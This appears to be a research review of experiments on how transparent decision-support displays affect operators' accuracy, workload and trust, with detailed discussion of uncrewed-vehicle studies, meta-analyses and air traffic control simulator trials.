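H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that operators accept. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The quantity d′ (d-prime) measures how well operators tell correct advice from wrong advice, and is 0 if they cannot tell them apart. The quantity c measures bias, and a more negative value means operators are more willing to agree with whatever the software recommends.

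| Display | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 76 | 14 | 82 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Reasons that expose errors | 72 | 6 | 86 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reasons that only reassure | 79 | 14 | 85 | 1.72 | −1.38 |

With the reassuring display, operators accept three more correct recommendations than before and the same number of wrong ones. Their d′ still rises almost as much as with the display that exposes errors, so a higher d′ is weak evidence of safety unless the correct rejection rate also rises.

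### Measuring understanding, effort and trust

Operators can make good decisions without understanding the situation, so some experimenters test situation awareness directly. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze the simulation, hide the screens, and ask operators what was happening and what will happen next. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is quicker because operators rate their own awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. The paper suggests that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

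Experimenters usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Some ask for a single rating from 1 to 10 after every trial, and others track eye movements. These measures are hard to interpret. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people who supervised a robot reported more workload when its messages were longer, mainly on the scale for physical demand, even though they only had more to read. Similarly, people may look longer at a display because it is confusing or because it contains something useful.

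Experimenters measure trust with questionnaires, usually after a block of trials, and reliance separately through acceptance and rejection rates.

### What 17 experiments found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments in safety-critical fields that compared degrees of transparency. From 1,714 records they kept 17 studies, the oldest from 2014. More than half were military. The results depended partly on the operator's job:

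| Operator's job | Studies | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Operators usually judged proposals more accurately, with no added workload, but response times went both ways |
| Supervise automation and step in | 5 | Awareness, workload and performance tended to improve, with exceptions |
| Only monitor | 6 | There was no clear pattern, and few studies measured performance |

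Only two studies found that transparency increased workload. This is surprising, since a more transparent display nearly always contains more to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that a good display can save effort by showing information that operators would otherwise have to work out or remember.

The evidence behind this pattern is thin in places. Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, and only five measured awareness, workload and performance together. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the studies used students or other members of the public. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because some studies reported too few numbers. The review therefore mostly counts how many studies found effects in each direction, which gives small, weak studies the same weight as large ones.

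The review reports no study in which decisions became less accurate. Later papers from the University of Western Australia, however, cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made participants more willing to agree with the software and worse at rejecting its wrong advice.

### Ship navigators and the time it takes to read reasons

Van de Merwe then tested transparency on professionals in his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which concerns software that steers a ship clear of other vessels while a person supervises. Researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor would need to know, and five navigators then helped to develop the displays. In the final experiment, 34 navigators judged 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display differed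 in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

Greater transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. But when the display included the reasoning, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions. Complex traffic slowed them down with every version of the display.

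A supervisor with several minutes before two ships meet probably has time for the delay, but an air traffic controller with a close conflict may not. This supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

### Nuclear operators and automation that follows procedures

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. Few other transparency experiments have come as close to real working conditions.

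The first two experiments studied automation of individual components, such as controllers that regulate a process and interlocks that block unsafe actions. A conventional control room can hide much of this activity. The transparent version showed it next to the relevant component and added displays that tracked particular controllers and programs in detail. The second experiment also used spoken messages. Crews reported better situation awareness when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. In the first experiment, where the feedback covered only what had failed, crews' awareness did not change.

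According to Van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of these two experiments, crews with transparent displays also responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations such as alarms, and were more successful at tasks such as completing every step of a start-up. They found the work less complex.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, starting up the plant from cold while the crew watched and intervened when it stopped. Two extra displays showed which part of the sequence was running, what the automation had already done, what it would do next, and any alerts. Without them, the crew had to infer the automation's progress from the state of the plant. The displays did not improve awareness, workload or task success, and crews who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information.

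Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to automation that acts more independently. Their experiments do not show that independence was the cause, because the location of the information also changed. Operators looking at a valve can see a note beside it explaining that an interlock has closed it, but they have to look away from the plant to read a separate list of completed steps. Van de Merwe and colleagues consider both explanations possible. An experiment could distinguish between them by displaying the activity of procedure automation beside the components it operates.

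A US Army experiment also found that transparency can compete with the main task. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, asked 24 qualified Army aviators to handle four simple tasks at once on a computer. Automation took over part of the work when a model of their workload triggered it. A transparent display showed what the automation was doing and why, while an opaque one did not.

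Vogl and colleagues expected the transparent display to reduce workload, but workload increased, and the aviators understood and anticipated events better with the opaque display. Transparency by itself did not significantly change their trust, which depended more on whether they could choose when to hand over a task. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the reasons only on demand or in suitable phases of flight. The tasks were generic laboratory exercises, so the size of the effect in a cockpit is unknown, but the result is a reason not to assume that trained people can absorb extra information without added workload.

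### The uncrewed-vehicle experiments in Western Australia

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested several ideas about transparency using small variations of one task. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover each vehicle, weighting these factors differently in each mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, can change the vehicles' scores. Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or picks the other, usually within 25 or 30 seconds.

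The basic display shows how much weight the Recommender gives each factor. The detailed display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rates higher on each factor, with bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. This lets participants spot its mistakes. For example, if the Recommender fails to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the graph. Some correct recommendations also contain a harmless mistake, so participants who rejected advice whenever they spotted an error would reject some correct advice.

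Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared this kind of detail with a simpler aid, a label showing how confident the software was in its advice. The 131 students each completed 200 missions, and the Recommender was right in 75% of them. Half the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, labels they had learned meant 90% and 60%.

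The detailed display raised the hit rate and d′, sped up correct decisions, and reduced workload. It also made students more willing to agree with the software, but did not change the correct rejection rate. These results match the pattern of the reassuring display in the invented example. The students improved by accepting more good advice, although the graphs also gave them the means to catch more bad advice.

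The confidence labels brought no overall benefit, although students used them. When confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, they took longer, and their d′ did not change. This may be partly because, if 60 of 100 low-confidence recommendations are correct, a person with no other information should still accept them all, and becoming more suspicious of them in general causes more errors than it prevents. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with an earlier study of pilots and icing, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule.

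Letting people choose when to see a system's reasons might also help them use those reasons better. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* with two experiments, involving 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Students asked for the detailed display in only about 41% of missions, although they didn't have to wait for it. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Twelve of the 73 students and 21 of the 88 never asked for it.

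Choosing the level of detail did not make participants' decisions more accurate than a fixed display did. Even the fixed detailed display helped less than in earlier experiments. In the first experiment, it raised the hit rate from 88% to 92%, fewer than two extra correct acceptances in 50 missions, and did not improve d′. In the second, it improved d′ only among students who had the detailed display in their last block of missions. Students apparently needed practice with the task before the extra information helped.

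Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six of the university's experiments. On average, the detailed display improved d′, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. The gain in d′ came from hits, with no reliable improvement in correct rejections. The bias towards agreement also grew.

### Reliability, time pressure and the effect of a recommendation

The benefit seems to depend on how reliable the advice is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared software that was right in 65% of missions with software that was right in 90%. With the less reliable software, greater transparency helped participants accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad. With the more reliable software, it did not stop them from accepting wrong advice. They may have stopped examining the reasons closely because the software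 was usually right. The second result matters for air traffic control, where nobody would deploy a tool that was wrong a third of the time.

Other experiments in the series varied the conditions under which people read the reasons:

- Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. Transparency improved accuracy, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit.
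- Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that participants checked the advice less often when they saw more of its reasoning, and that their accuracy did not improve. They checked more when a mistake was more costly.
- *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) added a prompt that told participants to slow down and check the display when their trust was out of line with the software's performance. The prompt did not improve their accuracy.

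All of these experiments combine added information with a recommendation, so they cannot show which of the two changes people's behaviour. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the two separately in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). Participants saw either no added information, a medium level or a high level, and each participant worked both with and without recommendations.

Recommendations about which vehicle to choose made participants faster and more accurate, but worse at judging whether the system's information was correct. Participants examined that information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the added information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. This result may not hold for displays such as LORD at Maastricht, because LORD shows trained controllers which actions are safe, while the Recommender's graphs show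 how it scored two options.

### Who benefits from seeing the reasons

Transparency can improve average performance without helping every operator. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants did the uncrewed-vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Seeing more of the system's reasoning helped participants use its advice more accurately if they had higher attention control, the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions, but did not help those with lower attention control.

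A likely explanation is that the reasons help only people who can compare them with the map, the weights and the recommendation in the time available. For others, the extra graphs may only add to a crowded screen. If so, the same display could make software more transparent to one operator but not to another with the same job and training, which supports the view that transparency is relative to the user.

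The finding might also matter for selecting and training operators, but it does not show that attention training would help. The experimenters assigned people to displays, not to levels of attention control, and people with better attention control may also differ in motivation or general ability. Air traffic controllers have passed demanding selection and training, so their attention control could vary less than students' does. But a controller in heavy traffic has far less attention to spare than a student handling one mission at a time.

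### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments, reached very different conclusions about transparency. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published one in 2023, and Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi completed the other at the University of Toronto the same year.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports that, in the work of Sargent and colleagues, introducing or increasing transparency raised trust (effect size 0.81) and dependence on the automation (0.45) and reduced errors (0.99). An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) found little evidence that transparency is a principle designers can apply generally.

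| | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 46 eligible experiments, with 10 in the comparison below |
| Comparison | More transparency against less, in many forms | One added type of information against the same display without it |
| Result | Errors fell by 0.99 | No average improvement in task performance established |

The analyses by Sargent and colleagues and by Rajabiyazdi differ mainly in what they compared. Sargent and colleagues could count an experiment that added the software's reasons, forecast and uncertainty all at once alongside experiments that made much smaller additions. Rajabiyazdi grouped experiments by how many types of information they added, so that each analysis compared similar increases in transparency. A single addition will tend to have a smaller effect than several together. Grouping also left few studies in each analysis, which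 makes the average less precise.

Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that one cannot conclude from the ten studies that transparency improves performance on average. This is not evidence that transparency has no effect, because the true average effect could be zero or a useful gain.

Rajabiyazdi also asked what would happen if a designer made a new system transparent, a harder question than whether transparency has helped on average. Suppose the average effect across ten experiments is 0.3, but the true effect varies widely between systems. A prediction interval, the range in which the effect for the next system will probably fall, might run from −0.7 to 1.3. A designer could then expect a modest benefit but would still have to allow for serious harm. The aviators who did worse with the transparent display show that harm is a real possibility.

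Neither analysis is conclusive. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked whether journals had favoured positive results, and found that many experiments reported their data selectively or incompletely. The larger analysis gives reasonable grounds for thinking that transparency has usually reduced errors where researchers have tried it, but the results were less favourable when the automation had failed. Errors fell by 1.02 in routine work but by only 0.44 after failures, while dependence rose by 0.22 in routine work and by 0.92 after failures. These averages may come from different experiments, but they fit the Western Australian finding that people who see more reasons also tend to agree more.

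Rajabiyazdi ran a separate experiment with explanations like those SHAP and LIME produce. A machine-learning model predicted whether parts of a hydraulic system, such as a pump or a valve, needed replacing. Twenty-four chemical engineering students saw a graph of how much each input contributed to the prediction, a set of decision rules, or both. The experiment produced no evidence that the explanations improved reliance, trust, performance or workload, though with so few participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

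### Students, short sessions and frequent errors

Most participants in the Western Australian experiments learned the task from presentations and about 20 practice missions, then worked for about two hours. They had no other knowledge for judging whether a recommendation was sound. An experienced controller can reject a bad turn without reading any explanation, because they know it would not work in that sector. Experiments with students cannot show whether explanations are more or less useful to such an expert.

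A two-hour session cannot show how operators will use a display after a year. They might learn to read it at a glance, as the practice effects suggest, or they might stop looking at it. Short sessions also leave out the gradual loss of skill that worries controllers. In the uncrewed-vehicle task, participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, but a controller who accepts a suggested turn rarely finds out whether the alternative would have been better.

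The error rates are artificial because experimenters have to give people plenty of wrong advice to measure how often they reject it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft set reliability at 75% partly to collect enough data, which gave each student 50 wrong recommendations. With a tool that was wrong once in 1,000 times, a participant would need about 50,000 recommendations to meet as many errors, and four out of five participants would meet none in a session of 200 missions. People who know that one recommendation in four is wrong have good reason to keep checking, so these experiments cannot show whether anyone would still check after months of correct advice. They may also overstate the benefit of transparency. Short ran experiments in which 208 and 163 people used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, and found signs that transparency helped most when the forecasts were less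 reliable.

The scripted explanations are artificial too. When the Recommender miscalculated, its graph showed the error accurately, so a careful participant could always find it. A post hoc explanation of a real model may misdescribe what the model did, so an operator could check it carefully, find nothing wrong, and accept a bad recommendation with more confidence.

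## Simulator trials with air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers, unlike the students in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, can compare advice with the solution they would have chosen themselves. Three European research projects, ARTIMATION, MAHALO and TAPAS, tested explanations on controllers or people about to become controllers. A later experiment at Delft University of Technology studied how people supervise drone traffic near an airport.

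### The heatmap trial in Toulouse

For ARTIMATION, Cartocci and colleagues recruited 21 people at France's civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years' operational experience. The other ten were students about to leave for their first control centre.

The trial compared two ways of showing a solution. The plain display, which Cartocci and colleagues call the black box, drew the advised flight paths, numbered the instructions in the order to give them, and showed how close the aircraft would come to each other. The heatmap display added green and red areas, based on the paths the algorithm had tried, to show where each aircraft could safely go.

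Hurter and colleagues describe the procedure in an earlier report on the same trial. For each conflict, a participant:

1. watched a 45-second video of the traffic
2. looked at the advised solution for up to 60 seconds, with the option of moving on after 30
3. drew the solution they would use
4. answered questions about the advice.

The participants wore a headset with eight electrodes, from which the researchers calculated two indices:

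workload = frontal theta / parietal alpha

approach = right frontal alpha − left frontal alpha

Theta and alpha are rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. During mental effort, theta tends to rise at the front of the head and alpha tends to fall further back, which raises the first index. The second index is supposed to show whether a person is drawn to something or recoils from it. After using each display, participants also rated statements about whether they would like to use the tool and whether it would improve their work.

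| Measure | Change with the heatmap | p for the display | p for experts against students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload index | Lower | .034 | .454 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | .048 | .002 |
| Expected effect on own performance | None established | .620 | < .001 |
| Approach index | Higher, but not significantly | .070 | .094 |

Students were more willing than experts to use the tool and expected more benefit from it, whichever display they had. The heatmap's effects did not differ significantly between the two groups, although a trial with 21 people could easily miss such a difference.

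The fall in workload was small by the measure Cartocci and colleagues report. The display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the index, largely because readings differed so much from person to person. The reported figures imply that it accounted for about 22% of the variation within each person's readings. The evidence that the effect is real is weaker than either percentage suggests, because each person's result for a display came from a single conflict and the researchers tested four outcomes. The usual correction for four tests requires a p-value below .0125, and neither the workload result nor the willingness result meets that threshold.

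### Two reports with opposite results

There is a bigger problem with the willingness result, which Cartocci and colleagues based on two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and the other about liking its interface. Hurter and colleagues had already combined the same statements and found the plain display significantly more acceptable than the heatmap (p = .033). The preference was clear among the experts but not significant among the students.

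The earlier analysis also included the storyboard, which presents the solution step by step, and the later one left it out. Omitting it could change the p-values, but it should not change which of the other two displays the same people preferred. Cartocci and colleagues cite the earlier report without explaining why the preference reversed, so the claim that the heatmap made controllers more willing to use the tool is unreliable.

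The interviews support the earlier result. All 11 experts preferred the plain display. Six of the ten students also chose it for future use, while three chose the heatmap and one chose the storyboard. The experts said the plain display was easier to understand and let them decide sooner. They worried that the heatmap would hide other information on the radar screen or distract them from events elsewhere in the sector.

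Some participants saw advantages in the heatmap. Students liked being able to work out their own solution from it, and it let users consider factors the algorithm ignored, such as turbulence. One controller found a coloured area easier to remember than a figure in degrees. But participants generally thought both the heatmap and the storyboard would be less useful in complex traffic, where they were most willing to accept help. For a simple conflict between two aircraft, most did not want advice.

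The experts' reservations were mainly about how the algorithm resolved conflicts, rather than how its advice was displayed. The experts sometimes move several aircraft a little so that no single flight takes a large detour, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. A heatmap can show a controller that other paths are safe, but it does not make the algorithm spread the delay across more flights.

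The lower workload is compatible with the complaints about clutter. Participants had up to a minute to consider a single conflict and no other aircraft to manage. A heatmap might make that task easier but still be a burden in a busy sector, where reading it would take time away from other traffic. The trial did not test this, and the controllers who predicted it were also speculating.

The approach index is even harder to interpret. Among experts it was highest for the storyboard, which none of them chose. Hurter and colleagues suggest that it captured an instinctive liking that the experts later overruled. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the difference between the storyboard and the plain display was not significant (p = .088).

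### What the Toulouse trial did not measure

Shahina Begum of ARTIMATION said the project set out to make AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable", according to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publicising research results. In line with that aim, the trial measured how participants felt about the advice and how hard they worked, but not whether they made good decisions.

Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors. The participants drew a solution for every conflict, so the researchers could have checked whether those solutions kept the aircraft apart, but neither report includes such a check. Neither mentions giving participants deliberately bad advice. The trial therefore cannot show whether the heatmap would help controllers reject an unsafe turn or make them more likely to accept one.

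The two reports also draw opposite practical conclusions. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that visual tools of this kind could be "broadly implemented" and might lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of tasks under time pressure, because controllers would have to compare the explained solution with their own. The interviews give some support to leaving explanations out of such tasks, while the case for broad use depends on a benefit to decisions that nobody measured.

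### Separating the explanation from the match with a controller's own style

When an advisory comes with an explanation, a controller may accept it because the explanation was convincing or because they would have done the same anyway. In the MAHALO trials, Westin and colleagues tried to separate these two reasons by varying how much information the screen showed and how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of working.

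Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. These were six different conflicts, each shown six times with the traffic pattern rotated to make it hard to recognise. Two kinds of advice were then prepared from these solutions, one based on what that controller usually did and one on what the group usually did. A third kind came from an optimising program that ignored the controllers' habits.

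Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and gave advice on one conflict per run. The screen showed the bare line, the line with coloured zones, or the line and zones with text giving the target distance. Over 18 runs, each controller worked through every combination of advice and display on each of two conflicts. Westin and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of advice and display separately.

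They analysed 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after dropping two because of faulty data. The kind of advice mattered, but personal advice did not always do best:

| Trial | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers usually accepted unchanged | Highest ratings for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | 6.6 miles | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, second conflict | 7.7 miles | No significant difference | Depended on the display |
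| Sweden, first conflict | 10.7 miles | Personal | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, second conflict | 10.5 miles | Personal and group | Personal and group |

The "personal" advice was less personal than its name suggests. Westin and colleagues had planned to train a machine-learning model on each controller, but they had too little data for it to work well. They instead based the advice on patterns in the controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much distance they left, so there was often no consistent style to copy.

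The optimised advice came about 20 seconds into the run in Italy and called for a small turn, while in Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and left much more distance between the aircraft. Controllers in Italy may have responded better to it as much because of the timing and the size of the turn as because of any match to their preferences.

The amount of information on the screen had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more information. In the second Italian conflict, more information raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised advice.

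Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers by the distance they had left between aircraft in the first session. One group's preferred distance was close to the one the optimised advice aimed for, and the other group's was further from it. In the second Italian conflict, with the most detailed display, the first group typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the second typically changed it by 2.57 miles. When shown more information, the first group generally responded the same or more favourably, and the second group less favourably. A plausible reason is that a stated distance lets a controller see at once whether the advice suits them.

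This comparison was a follow-up analysis, and its individual results are unreliable. With seven measures, four conflicts and three displays, 84 comparisons between the groups were possible, and about four would be significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, ten of which favour the controllers whose preferences were closer to the advice, so the overall pattern is probably real.

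Acceptance also meant something different in the two countries. The Swedish controllers could reject an advisory and instruct the other aircraft instead. The Italian controllers could change the advised turn or use a different altitude, but only for the aircraft the software had chosen. Because every kind of advice was meant to keep the aircraft safely apart, the trials measured how controllers respond to advice they like more or less, rather than to advice that is right or wrong.

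### Whether well-matched advice makes explanations unnecessary

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) turn the MAHALO results into design guidelines. They conclude that personalised advice with little explanation brings the greatest benefit, and that transparency is not required "as long as the system is doing the right thing".

A controller has to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, even when its advice matches their own style. A familiar-looking turn might be based on outdated wind data or fail to account for a third aircraft, and its familiarity would give the controller less reason to check. The trials included no such advice, so they cannot show that explanations are unnecessary in these cases, only that explanations add little to a controller's acceptance of advice they already like.

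Advice tailored to a controller can also copy that controller's inefficient habits, so Cocchioni and colleagues recommend checking it against the usual measures of air traffic performance. They prefer a system that looks for the best solution, adjusts it to the controller's preferences where that does no harm, and explains any departure from those preferences. They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, so that the controller does not have to compare two finished plans.

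According to Cartocci and colleagues, Fennedy and colleagues found that explanations are most valuable when controllers disagree with an advisory or have to document a decision.

### TAPAS: conflicts and traffic flow in Spain

The TAPAS project tested two systems with staff of the Spanish air navigation company ENAIRE. One helped controllers resolve conflicts, and the other helped flow managers plan the next day's traffic. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a three-day exercise for each system in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. Both exercises covered three ways of working: with methods close to today's, with software that proposed solutions for a person to approve, and with software that acted while a person monitored it.

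The flow-management system detected "hotspots", sectors where expected traffic exceeds capacity by more than 10%. It treated each flight as an agent that could add as much as 10 minutes of ground delay at every step of a simulated day, until the hotspots disappeared. A separate decision tree imitated the agents' choices and supplied reasons for and against each delay. Flow managers could open these reasons on a second screen and see how the solution had developed step by step.

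The controllers found the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure. They said they would not consult the step-by-step detail while working, but thought it would be more useful in training and certification. For their own decisions, they wanted to know what a plan would do to each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect. They also wanted to trace a measure down to the individual flights when necessary.

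More explanation would not have solved all the flow managers' problems. The system dealt with every hotspot at once, so a manager who disliked one part of a plan had to accept or reject the whole plan. The managers also wanted assurance that the system did not favour particular airlines or countries, which no explanation of a single flight's delay could give.

The flow managers were willing to let the software act on its own with few explanations, provided it worked. They already rely on CASA, a Eurocontrol program that assigns delays automatically. They cannot see how it works but trust it because it resolves the imbalances. Flow managers have far more time than controllers, so lack of time cannot be the only reason operators leave explanations unread.

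The controllers in the iXGB paper, who saw explanations of predicted take-off delays, also wanted information they could act on. For instance, a flow manager can act on a flow restriction but not on the time of day, no matter how much it contributes to the prediction.

The conflict-resolution system predicted conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead in two high-altitude sectors controlled from Madrid. For each conflict, it listed the aircraft involved, the time left, the closest distance, the severity and a ranked set of possible instructions. Controllers could hide any column they did not need. The system had no separate explanations because Valle and colleagues thought the list would be enough, since controllers would have little time for anything more.

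The controllers quickly understood the conflicts and the proposed solutions. They found a separate picture of the flight paths redundant because the radar screen already showed them. During the trials, the researchers moved the table from a second screen onto the radar display, which the controllers welcomed because they did not have to look away from the traffic. They wanted the system to show one solution by default rather than a ranking, with the option of seeing others.

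The controllers also tended to accept solutions they would not have chosen, as long as these solved the conflict. Most said that more information would not have changed their understanding, which they got mainly from their own experience. Some of their complaints were about the quality of the advice. For example, they wanted it to stay within each aircraft's maximum altitude and to include the instruction that returns the aircraft to its route.

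In some runs the software malfunctioned while acting on its own. The controllers noticed every time and took over. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues expected it of well-trained controllers, who had spent only a few days with the system. The controllers worried that, over the long term, people who mostly monitored would gradually lose the skill to take over in a difficult situation.

Valle and colleagues conclude that reliable solutions matter more than explanations, especially for conflicts, and that trust comes from using a system that works. The trials are a weak test of this because they compared different ways of dividing the work rather than displays with and without explanations, and relied on questionnaires, observation and discussion. They show what controllers felt they needed, but not whether more information would have helped them catch more of the software's mistakes.

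### Supervising drones around an airport

If large numbers of drones fly near airports, nobody will be able to direct each one by hand. Software will plan their routes, and a person will watch for dangerous situations and step in. In a Delft thesis, *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou (2025) studied what that person would need to see.

Zou and Borst had tested their taxonomy with a questionnaire, in which controllers and drone experts could only say what they expected to find useful. The experiment that followed recorded which information operators used while managing changing traffic under time pressure. In practice, the most useful information was how close a drone and a crewed aircraft would get to each other.

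When the route-planning software failed, operators typically looked for more information about which restrictions had changed and how the algorithm had searched for a route. They used it partly to understand the failure and partly to decide what to do about it.

The type of algorithm also seemed to matter. Graph-based algorithms search a network of possible points and connections, while sampling-based ones try random points and join them into a branching tree. Zou suggests that sampling-based algorithms may be easier to supervise, because a picture of the tree shows which areas the software has searched and which are probably free of conflicts. An operator could use the picture to find a route even when the software had not found one.

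In a separate study, Zou varied how much of an algorithm's search people could see, using six levels. Understanding generally rose with the level, but not steadily. When an algorithm did something unexpected that the extra information didn't explain, people could end up more confused than they would have been without the information. People who did not know the algorithm often needed to see the whole process to understand it. This takes time, so it is better suited to a classroom than to a live emergency.

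### When an explanation helps during live control

"No explanation" meant different things in these trials. The plain display in Toulouse already showed how close the aircraft would come to each other, whereas the bare line in MAHALO did not. An expert who preferred the plain Toulouse display rejected the heatmap but kept the predicted distance, which proved the most useful item in the Delft experiment. Zou and Borst observe that ARTIMATION, MAHALO and TAPAS used different methods but all built their displays around the proposed solution and its expected outcome.

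The table compares what operators used or asked for in different situations, and how good the evidence is.

| Situation | Useful information | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine conflict | Closest distance, time left and one proposed action | Operators' use of the distance at Delft, and controllers' comments in TAPAS |
| Advice that differs from the controller's plan | The distance it aims for, and why it might be better | MAHALO ratings for the distance, but no test of the reasons |
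| Failure of the software | What changed, and where the algorithm has searched | Operators' behaviour at Delft |
| Planning the next day's traffic | Effects on each sector, traceable to single flights | Flow managers' comments in TAPAS |
| Training and review | The algorithm's reasoning in detail | Participants' opinions in ARTIMATION and TAPAS |

During live control, then, the case is strongest for showing controllers what will happen to the aircraft. A controller can quickly check a predicted distance against the 5-mile minimum and their own preference without understanding the algorithm. An explanation of how it reached its answer takes longer to read and often does not affect the decision.

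The hardest case is when the system's advice differs from the controller's own plan. The controller then has the most reason to want an explanation, but also has two plans to compare and less time to compare them. One controller in Toulouse was reluctant to accept someone else's solution for fear of being unable to recover if it went wrong.

Both the Toulouse participants and the MAHALO guidelines favour letting controllers call up further information when they want it. This would keep the radar screen clear, but controllers would have to recognise when they need to look. The Western Australian students, who could request details in the same way, did so in fewer than half their missions.

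Similarly, when the software fails, operators most want to know about its inner workings but have the least time to learn about them, so they would need to know the display beforehand. In TAPAS, users valued explanations during training but stopped consulting them once they understood how the software approached a problem. Hurter and colleagues therefore suggest using the more detailed displays to train controllers and to review unexpected behaviour afterwards, and simpler displays for live traffic.

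This is a reasonable proposal, but no trial has trained one group with detailed explanations and another without them, then compared how the two handled bad advice. Two controllers in Toulouse also warned that introducing such tools early might lead trainees to copy the software's methods before they had developed their own, which would leave them less able to judge its advice independently.

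## Interviews with controllers and observation of their work

Acceptance rates and workload indices measure how controllers respond to advice, but not why. One controller may reject an advised turn because it is unsafe, and another because it would create an awkward problem for the next sector. In the heatmap trial, Cartocci and colleagues learned from the interviews that experts disliked how the algorithm shared out detours among flights. To find such reasons, researchers can interview controllers, ask them to think aloud while they watch software, or observe them at work. Interviews can cover systems that do not exist yet, but people may be wrong about what they would do. Observation shows what they actually do, though only with tools already in the control room.

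### How controllers learn where a tool goes wrong

In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report on observations in two UK operations rooms and in training simulators. They also talked with 12 controllers and with college instructors, for about an hour each time.

These controllers relied on tools they knew to be imperfect. One described a tool that showed many possible conflicts whenever the controller wanted an aircraft to climb. At least half were never conflicts, and the skill lay in ruling them out. Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time and watched it more closely in situations where it had misled them before. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), a controller puts the accuracy of short-term conflict alerts at roughly 98%. These figures are impressions of what may be different tools, not measured error rates.

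Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for the boundaries between situations where a tool is dependable and situations where it is not. Knowing these boundaries can be more useful than knowing the tool's overall accuracy. Suppose a tool gives 100 warnings, 10 of them false. If the false ones occur at random, a controller has to check all 100 to find them, but if eight of them are among the 20 warnings about climbing aircraft, checking those 20 finds most of them.

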